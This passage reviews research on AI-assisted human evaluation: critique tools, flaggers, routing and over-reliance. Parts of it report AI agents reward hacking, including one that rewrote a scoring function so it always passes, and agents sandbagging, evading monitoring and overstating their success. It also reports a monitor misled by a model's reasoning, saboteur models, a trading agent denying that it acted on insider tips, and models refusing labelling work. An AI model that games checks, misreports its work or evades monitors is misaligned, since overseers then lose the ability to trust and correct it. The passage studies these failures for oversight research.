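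A company study from November 2026, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues), comes closer to a comparison. It describes how reviewers at Anoki check AI-generated video advertisements against photographs of the product. AI judges list possible problems scene by scene. Reviewers must accept or reject each one, and can add problems the judges missed.

For 60 advertisements, the researchers collected reviews both with and without the AI findings. Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the findings and 26% without them. One person reviewed the same advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. This reviewer seems to have lost concentration when working without the findings. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, and the median time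 per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no steady decline with the findings.

Reviews took longer with the findings (a median of 4.1 minutes, compared with 2.9 without them), but the extra time does not explain the difference in how many scenes people marked. In unaided reviews that took 4.1 minutes or longer, people marked 35% of scenes. With the findings, the majority marked 65% of the scenes in those advertisements.

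Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell how many of the additional marks were correct. In a separate test, people labelled scenes without seeing the product judge's output, and only 46% of the judge's flags were correct. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its findings. The advertisements in the main study probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct, but the reviewers could also have accepted some findings because they trusted the judge too much. The main round had only five reviewers, all from within the company.

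### Highlighted passages

A highlight is quicker to read than a critique, but the evaluator has to work out why the passage matters. How useful highlights are depends largely on what they mark. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had AI models highlight the facts in a question and then the parts of the answer that used them. These highlights showed what the answer was based on but didn't point to possible errors.

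In the experiment, 63 students each checked 10 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy where the AI answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
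| Accuracy where the AI answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made people faster and more inclined to accept an answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their average accuracy would fall from 75.5% to 69.7%. Highlights improve overall accuracy only when more than about 75% of the AI's answers are right, because they raise accuracy by 5.7 points on right answers and lower it by 17.4 points on wrong ones. If 90% were right, overall accuracy would rise from 78.2% to 81.5%, but people would accept 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%.

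Participants' scores varied widely, and the small gain on right answers could easily be due to chance. The loss on wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance. A likely explanation is that the highlights made each answer look well grounded in the question, even when it used the facts incorrectly.

A second experiment combined highlights with a clearer layout and got better results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 students each checked ten AI solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive displays that presented the solution as text, lines of code or a diagram. These displays gave each variable its own colour, summarised the problem and let the reader step through the solution.

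Students who used the diagram located the faulty step in 85.2% of the wrong solutions, compared with 66.1% for ordinary text. The other two interactive displays reached about 80%. All three differences from ordinary text were statistically significant. Students were also slightly faster with the interactive displays, taking 57.9 seconds per solution with the diagram and 64.7 with ordinary text. However, the pairwise time differences could be due to chance.

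The students also judged whether each solution was correct, and were right 85.6% of the time with the diagram and 73.5% with ordinary text. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The students' accuracy at locating the faulty step is better evidence that the display helped, because the step is much harder to guess. Since each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the displays also led people to reject good work.

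The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Nguyen and colleagues added colour to a block of text, while Zhou and colleagues also separated the steps and showed how each value led to the next. A student using the diagram could check the link between two steps, which is where many errors occur. Neither study marked suspected errors, so neither tests the effect of an assistant highlighting the dosing paragraph in Report A because something there looked wrong.

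### Flags that decide what a person reads

When there are thousands of outputs, the assistant may have to choose which ones a person sees at all. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson measured how well AI models could do this with transcripts of AI agents at work. People at METR had already labelled the transcripts for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) and sandbagging (hiding what the agent can do).

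With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught one easy case, in which an agent that had to write a Rust program instead changed the scoring function so that it would always pass. The sandbagging figure is less certain to apply elsewhere, because researchers produced most of those examples by telling agents to sabotage a task and then editing the instructions out of the agents' reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

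When misbehaviour is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and a flagger detects 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It produces 19 true flags (0.95 × 20) and 49 false ones (0.05 × 980), so only about 28% of its flags are right.

Assuming that 2% are bad is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%. The two groups may overlap.

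The following invented flaggers show how the trade-off works for the same 1,000 transcripts:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% | 1 |
| 100% | 20% | 20 | 196 | 9% | 0 |

Even the last flagger cuts the number of transcripts a person reads from 1,000 to 216. But after ten false alarms for every real case, a tired evaluator may start to dismiss flags without reading carefully. OpenTools' news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, which would make two flags in five correct.

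Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic shows why. If the flagger's error rates are known, then

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 68 flags in 1,000 transcripts, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct even though most individual flags are wrong. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed rates. If the flagger's true false-alarm rate were 6%, it would produce about 78 flags, and someone still assuming 5% would estimate that 3% of the transcripts were bad.

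An assistant can also rank items instead of sorting them into flagged and unflagged. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, scored each for worrying behaviour and wrote an overall report. The report and the average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all three within two hours and judged neither harmless model a likely saboteur.

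The AI auditor had scored almost all the incriminating transcripts correctly. Averaging the scores obscured these transcripts because all five models sometimes behaved erratically. A ranked list kept the worst cases visible to a person. The study involved only one researcher and five models, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Treutlein and colleagues also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

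### Less attention to unflagged parts

An evaluator who trusts the assistant's flags may read everything else less carefully. The most direct evidence comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. In their experiment, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Each developer was meant to review one program unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a review listing every planted problem, but not everyone finished all three. The researchers had written the review that listed every problem themselves but presented it as AI-generated.

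Developers who started from a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those without help commented on widely varying parts of the code. The developers with a review kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. They reported a larger number of minor problems than unaided developers, but not a larger number of serious ones. They saved no time, even with the complete review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

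The number of serious problems developers found didn't change significantly, so the study doesn't show that they missed any they would have found alone. It does show that their attention narrowed, which matters most when several people review the same output. Suppose the assistant misses a serious bug that each unaided reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting. At least one of three independent reviewers would find it 66% of the time. If flags elsewhere in the code cut each reviewer's chance to 10%, that would fall to 27%.

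The advertisement study fits this pattern. In scenes that more than one person reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems the AI judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Reviewers may have paid less attention where there was no flag, but the unflagged problems may also have been subtler, or some of the lone reviewers may have been wrong.

The loss is greater when people never look at unflagged material. Reviewers in that study marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews. If the company had skipped the script question whenever the AI judge found nothing, it would have dropped the question from 60 of them. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore ask reviewers every question about every advertisement.

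A flagger can also miss the same kind of problem repeatedly. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI screen of more than 140,000 transcripts missed the behaviour it was meant to find. Claude's written reasoning had led the AI monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it was given that reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the actions and their results.

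Reading a random sample of unflagged items can reveal a failure on this scale. If the flagger catches only 10 of the 20 bad transcripts in the same set of 1,000, a person who reads 100 of the unflagged ones has about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 it missed. If the flagger missed only one, the chance is about 11%.

### Finding flaws and judging the whole output

An evaluator can find more flaws and still make a worse choice, just as correct rubric scores can add up to the wrong ranking. Suppose the assistant lists nine faults in Report B, all repetition or clumsy wording, and three in Report A, including the incorrect dose. Every critique is valid, but an evaluator who counts the faults without considering how serious they are will choose Report A.

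Critiques also tend to make people stricter. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who had critiques gave the model's summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques, and they found at least one fault in 78% of the summaries, up from 54%. The experiment had no reference ratings to compare against, so the lower ratings may be more accurate or just harsher.

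If critiques lower the ratings of both reports by 0.7, the gap between them stays the same, so training data based on comparisons would not change. Critiques improve comparisons only if they lower the worse report's rating by more. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task in which people compared answers, but found it harder to work with, so their main results are about finding flaws.

Noticing a problem doesn't always change an overall rating either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's assessments, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings about equally often, 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% after a correct assessment.

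The most important test for training is to train one model on critique-assisted judgments and another on unaided judgments, then see which is better. McAleese and colleagues describe this as the ideal experiment but considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that a critic can also add its own biases. If a critic regularly treats clumsy prose as a serious fault, the evaluators who rely on it will all make the same mistake, and training will reinforce it.

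## What happens when the assistant is wrong

When an assistant is wrong, some evaluators follow it, and this may not show in their average accuracy. Shi and colleagues found an example when they studied a simpler form of help than subtask delegation, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave evaluators up to three candidate answers to a question, each with a short reason. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's preferred answer was wrong, so they shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each one.

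With this help, the accuracy of the majority answer barely changed overall (from 62.5% to 61.7%), but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own.

### How gains and losses cancel out

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. For the overall figures to come out as they did, evaluators' accuracy on those questions must have risen from about 76% to 84%. For every 1,000 questions, evaluators' correct answers break down like this:

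| | Unaided | With candidate answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 | 545 | +47 |
| 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 72 | −55 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 | −8 |

The middle row matters most to a developer who already has Sonnet's answers, because it counts the model errors that people would correct. Those corrections fell by more than 40%.

With a better model, the loss would not show up in the average. If Sonnet had been right on 90% of the questions and accuracy had changed by the same amounts within each group, overall accuracy would have risen by about 5 points, even though evaluators would still have corrected over 40% fewer of its errors.

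As with subtask delegation, the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also sorted questions by Sonnet's standalone answers, which could differ from the advice evaluators saw. On FACTS Search, where accuracy fell by 26.3 points, the standalone Sonnet could search the web but the assistant could not. Web access can't explain every drop, though, because accuracy also fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed plans that a household robot should refuse as unsafe, a task that doesn't depend on web search.

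Xu and colleagues got a milder result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points (to 60.9%) where the model was right and by 5.3 points (to 24.6%) where it was wrong. The second gain was not statistically significant and, judging by the confidence intervals, the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

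These evaluators did not get worse where the model was wrong, so the averages don't show over-reliance in the strict sense. But they adopted a suggestion 61.0% of the time when the model was wrong. They were right in 22.0% of the cases where they adopted one, compared with 28.9% when they rejected its suggestions.

Under-reliance was at least as common as over-reliance. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, the unaided majority was right but the assisted majority followed the model to a wrong answer. On 20, the assisted majority was wrong even though one of the two suggestions was correct.

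*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers gained more from an assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The reviewers were assessing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement. Assisted reviewers followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

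### Why evaluators follow wrong advice

In one case Shi and colleagues examined, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied acting directly on them. Evaluators had to judge whether its message was deceptive. The reference label was "no" because the message disclosed the tips, and all three unaided evaluators gave that answer. Evaluators who had an assistant doubted the wrong answer, "yes", but chose it anyway.

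The assistant offered both "yes", on the grounds that the agent was trying to hide the real basis for the trade, and "no", on the grounds that the agent had partly disclosed it. All three assisted evaluators answered "yes", with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%, compared with 75%, 75% and 50% for the unaided group. The label is debatable, since the agent's denial looks false, but the candidate answers clearly led the assisted evaluators to an answer they weren't sure of.

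One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues found that when evaluators passed over a correct suggestion on reasoning puzzles and science questions, it was often the second of the two. But Shi and colleagues shuffled their candidates, and people still chose a correct alternative to the model's preferred answer only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on pairs of chatbot replies. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing at random would have given 50%.

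Order can't explain that result. Some evaluators would have made the same mistake unaided, but the model's reasons may also have made its preferred answer more convincing. That would fit the earlier fact-checking experiments, in which explanations for wrong verdicts did harm. It would also fit *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and people judged less accurately when the adviser was more skilled. In the 2025 extended version of a paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues describe the same pattern in later work with AI advisers. Judges agreed more with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result.

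How much effort checking takes may matter too. Xu and colleagues read through the questions on which suggestions had changed people's answers. Correct suggestions helped most with long texts, where they gave people something specific to look for. Wrong suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as evaluating deeply nested true-or-false expressions, which a careful person can solve but may prefer to skip.

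A case from Shi and colleagues fits this explanation. A chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided evaluators recognised the deception, taking 22 to 50 seconds. Two of the three who saw the candidates missed it, and the two valid timings in that group were 9 and 28 seconds. This evidence comes from individual questions that the researchers examined afterwards. A proper test would vary how hard an answer is to check and keep everything else the same.

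A fourth explanation is that people defer because they believe the assistant knows more than they do. This is often sensible, since someone who can only guess does better by following a model that is usually right, but they will then catch none of its errors.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied deference in people who had time to check. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one:

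1. Participants gave the probability that each answer was correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also read guidelines from GPT-4 on how to check that answer.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Despite their research, neither group did better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

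Research helped on average. In the group without guidelines, it roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer, enough to move someone from 60% to about 76%. But most of GPT-4's answers were correct, so most of the added confidence went to correct answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, people still became more confident in its answer after their research, though by less than when it was right.

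Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. One felt they had to lean towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

The guidelines were also poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who followed the other suggestions could spend 20 minutes on background reading and never reach the relevant rule. Everyone in the study saw GPT-4's answer, so we can't tell how well they would have done if they had done the same research without an answer to confirm.

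A pilot with 192 people and an older model gave a similar result. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw arguments for both answers reached 73%.

Recchia and colleagues re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and accuracy was lower in longer conversations. Hard questions probably caused longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But the results are consistent with people using a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

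A person who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer can score higher than either would alone, without catching any of the model's errors. If a person knows 40% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, they score 55%. If they defer to a model that is right 70% of the time instead of guessing, they score 82%. On harder questions, where they know only 5% of the answers, deferring gives 71.5%, barely more than the model alone.

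### Judging before seeing the advice

If seeing an answer biases people, they could commit to their own judgment first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

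Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these three designs with suggestions that appeared immediately with an explanation, and with no AI at all. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Designs that prompt thinking first |
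|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with immediate suggestions and 48% of the time with the three other designs. Those designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is best.

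Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that under-reliance increased. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table's figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People also found these designs more complex and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can itself reduce performance.

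People who have committed to a judgment may also be slow to change it. In *EduPanel*, experts gave their own ratings first. For 81% of the AI judge's correct assessments, none of the experts revised a rating, though some of their ratings may already have agreed with the AI.

### Hiding the verdict or arguing both sides

In the earlier fact-checking experiments, showing quotations without a verdict caused no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong, but it helped less when the assistant was right.

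In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One assistant suggested a single provision and gave a reason. Another gave arguments for and against several provisions without suggesting one. Each person who had an assistant saw correct help on one illegal post and a planted error on another.

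When the assistant's help contained an error, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. When they chose wrongly, their choice was also legally closer to the right one. When the help was correct, people decided faster with the single suggestion. The single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote for reporting a post, and sometimes made them worse.

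In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser made no significant difference (51.25% before and 48.75% after). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and people tended to become more confident whether or not they were right.

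These comparisons favor debate because the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make the adviser artificially weak, and that a fairer comparison would let it choose which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human judges do better than a leading model giving its own best answer.

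Debate also takes time. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had up to 600 words to read per question. Showing people opposing cases had mixed results in the earlier fact-checking experiments, where the two sides did not respond to each other.

### Warnings and training

Warnings take almost no time but seem to do little. In both the GPT-4 and the DeepMind experiments, people trusted wrong answers despite being warned. An evaluator can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, so someone who took it seriously might reject good advice as well as bad.

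A warning on particular answers would be more useful if the assistant could identify which ones were likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure was not significantly better than giving an ordinary explanation. Real models often can't provide a useful warning anyway. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

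There is less direct evidence for training evaluators. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists and other prompts used during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgment. Practice may not protect people from wrong advice, since even the experienced DeepMind fact-checkers did worse with the assistant's full output than without help. Evaluators must also be paid for the hours they spend training before it brings any benefit.

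### Shared blind spots and deliberate deception

An assistant is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the system whose output it helps to judge. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that developers who use an AI judge to choose between versions of a medical system can end up favouring versions whose errors the judge overlooks. The same could happen when people rely on an assistant to find errors.

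In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, 20 contain an error the assistant usually catches and 5 contain one it never does. If it catches 18 of the first kind and the evaluator rejects those reports, 82 remain, and only 7 of them contain an error. But 5 of those 7 errors are the kind the assistant never catches, compared with 5 of the original 25. If developers train on the accepted reports and repeat the process, nothing in it will reduce errors of this kind.

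Deliberate deception is even harder to catch, because the assistant could choose errors that the evaluator is unlikely to check. Experiments that assign advisers wrong answers to argue for only partly test this, because the advisers don't choose when to lie or first build trust by giving honest answers.

How much an evaluator can still verify depends on the form of help. Suppose an assistant either shares Report A's mistaken belief that patients took 50 mg of the blood-pressure drug or wants to protect the report:

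- **Summaries** leave the least to verify. The assistant can drop the dose from both summaries, and an evaluator who reads nothing else has no sign that it is missing.
- **Decomposition** helps if the evaluator writes the questions and answers them from the trial's documents. If the assistant writes them, it can leave out the dose, and if it also fills in the answers, the evaluator may only be approving its verdicts.
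- **Directed attention** lets the evaluator check every flaw that the assistant reports. It gives them nothing to check when the assistant stays silent about the dose and flags clumsy sentences in Report B.
- **Evidence** leaves the most to verify, provided the evaluator can get the source without the assistant's help. If they ask what the protocol gives as the dose, the assistant must quote the 5 mg line, invent another or claim to find nothing. A search of the protocol would expose either of the last two.

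Even with evidence, the evaluator has to think to ask about the dose. They could get the protocol from the trial's organisers and check a random sample of Report A's claims against it, so that the assistant chooses neither the source nor the questions. But like random checks of a summary, these checks would usually miss a single wrong dose.

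## Whether an assisted human adds anything to an AI rater

Most of the experiments so far compare assisted people with unassisted people. A developer who could use an AI rater instead needs to compare assisted people with the AI rater alone. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the majority answer of unassisted people was right on 80.6% of the sentences, and the AI rater was right on 87.7%. Help that raised people's accuracy to 85% would be a clear success in the first comparison, but the developer would still get better labels, at lower cost, by using the AI rater alone.

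People who are less accurate overall than an AI rater can still be useful if they are right in some cases where the AI is wrong. The gain depends on how often that happens and on whether anyone can tell which cases those are.

### What perfect selection could add

Shi and colleagues sorted their 3,957 questions by who answered correctly, comparing the majority answer of three unaided people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone:

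| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

On 12.7% of the questions, using the human answer would correct an AI error. On 15.5%, it would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong human one. Now imagine a perfect selector that picks the right answer whenever either side has it. Its accuracy can be worked out from either side:

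AI accuracy + share where only the human is right = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

human accuracy + share where only the AI is right = 62.5% + 15.5% = 78.0%

The gain over the better rater is therefore the smaller of the two shares, here 12.7 points. Combining two raters who are each right 65% of the time gains nothing if they always fail on the same questions.

Human and AI errors overlapped a good deal in this study, since questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 21.7%, because people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

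However, adding a second AI model to Sonnet would have offered less than adding people. On the test questions, perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and people. People were slightly less accurate than either model, but their mistakes resembled Sonnet's less than Gemini's did.

### Routing by confidence

A perfect selector would have to know the right answers already. The practical substitute is routing, which papers also call hybridisation: a rule decides item by item whether to use the human's or the AI rater's judgment. The rule usually relies on the AI's confidence. In the DeepMind study, it worked like this:

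1. The AI rater gives a verdict on a sentence, with a confidence based on how often its repeated runs agreed.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, here 62%, the AI's verdict stands.
3. If it is at or below the threshold, several people judge the sentence, and their majority answer replaces the AI's verdict.

Routing changes overall accuracy by

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on them)

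The rule sent people 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and unaided people on 71.3%, so routing gained 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The gain was larger when people could see the assistant's search results and selected quotations:

| Who judges the 280 sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 87.7% |
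| Unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The human figures are for majority answers, so they are higher than the individual scores from the comparison of ten groups. Both increases in overall accuracy were statistically significant. Routing was essential, because assisted people who judged every sentence still did worse than the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may have made routing look better than it would on new sentences. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%. In a later wave with new human judgments, routing to unaided people at the same threshold reached 90.3%. The choice of threshold therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, although all these comparisons used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

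The extra gain from quotations is less certain. The researchers collected the judgments made with quotations later than the unaided ones and invited everyone who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain. In the later wave, when both groups came from the same experienced pool, routing reached 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. People still improved on the AI rater alone, but showing them quotations made almost no difference.

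### Why routing often gains so little

Two later studies found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the best routing rule was right on 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so routing captured about a twentieth of the possible gain. The researchers estimated that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

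Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. This estimate is generous because, for each combination, they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test questions.

The comparison was also demanding, since people did better on some datasets and the AI did better on others. Across all the test questions pooled together, routing beat the AI alone by at most 1.3 points. That gain came from pairing Gemini with people who had subtask help. Routing scored 66.2% there, but those people scored 66.5% without it.

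The studies' results differ partly because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in some studies than in others. Researchers often measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC differs from calibration, which measures whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to send to people.

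Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. GPT-5-mini's was about 0.81 on the full benchmark used by Xu and colleagues, but only about 0.50 on the deception tasks. Recalibration can't fix the result on the deception tasks, because the confidence scores there contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

Even when an AI's confidence predicts its errors well, sending the questions it is unsure about to people helps only if they answer those questions more accurately than the AI does. In the DeepMind study, the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on those it passed on. People's accuracy was also lower on the second group, but it fell less. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, the AI was right on 37.7% of the 122 low-confidence test questions and the majority answer from unaided people was right on 35.2%, so sending all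 of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

When an AI gives inconsistent answers to the same question, whether a person is more likely to be right can also depend on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these questions, people were right more often on those about cultures (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

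Another problem is that people never see the AI's confident errors. Even in the successful DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people judged. The AI's confidence on the other 125 was above the threshold, so even flawless human judges would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

In 39 cases involving unsafe plans for household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people answered correctly. The rule for combining their answers chose the side with higher confidence and used the AI's answer in a tie, so even a unanimous human group could not change the result.

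### Routing by the type of question

Developers could instead route questions by their content. Xu and colleagues found that in conversations with a deceptive tutor, people noticed attempts to coax out someone's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. On questions that needed a web search, people corrected the AI on simple lookups but did worse when they had to combine several facts.

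Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. On average across eight datasets, this method scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on deceptive messages and lost 6.9 on questions about cultures. The choices were also unstable, since adding worked examples to the instructions changed whether the person or the AI was chosen for 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

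A more basic problem is that help can undo the benefit of routing uncertain questions to people. When Sonnet judged the case of the trading agent that received insider tips, its confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to pass the question to people. They would have corrected Sonnet's error if they were working unaided, but not if they had seen its candidate answers.

### When a person and an AI decide together

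In routing, the human and AI judgments stay separate, and a rule determines which one to use. Alternatively, a person can consult the AI on every item and make the final decision. The best-known early success of this approach is a 2022 chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic. People using an unreliable assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people without it on exam questions and on time-limited questions about long passages.

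If people achieved this result by answering the questions they knew and deferring on the rest, as the later reanalysis suggests, they were routing the questions themselves, based on their own confidence. As models improve, people know fewer things that the models don't, so they add less.

OpenAI's work on CriticGPT had a more mixed result. As Jain and colleagues note, people working with CriticGPT did not outperform the model alone, although they invented fewer bugs. Whether the person is worth including depends on how much false reports matter. A programmer who has to investigate every alleged bug may prefer the team, while someone who wants to miss as few bugs as possible has little reason to include the person.

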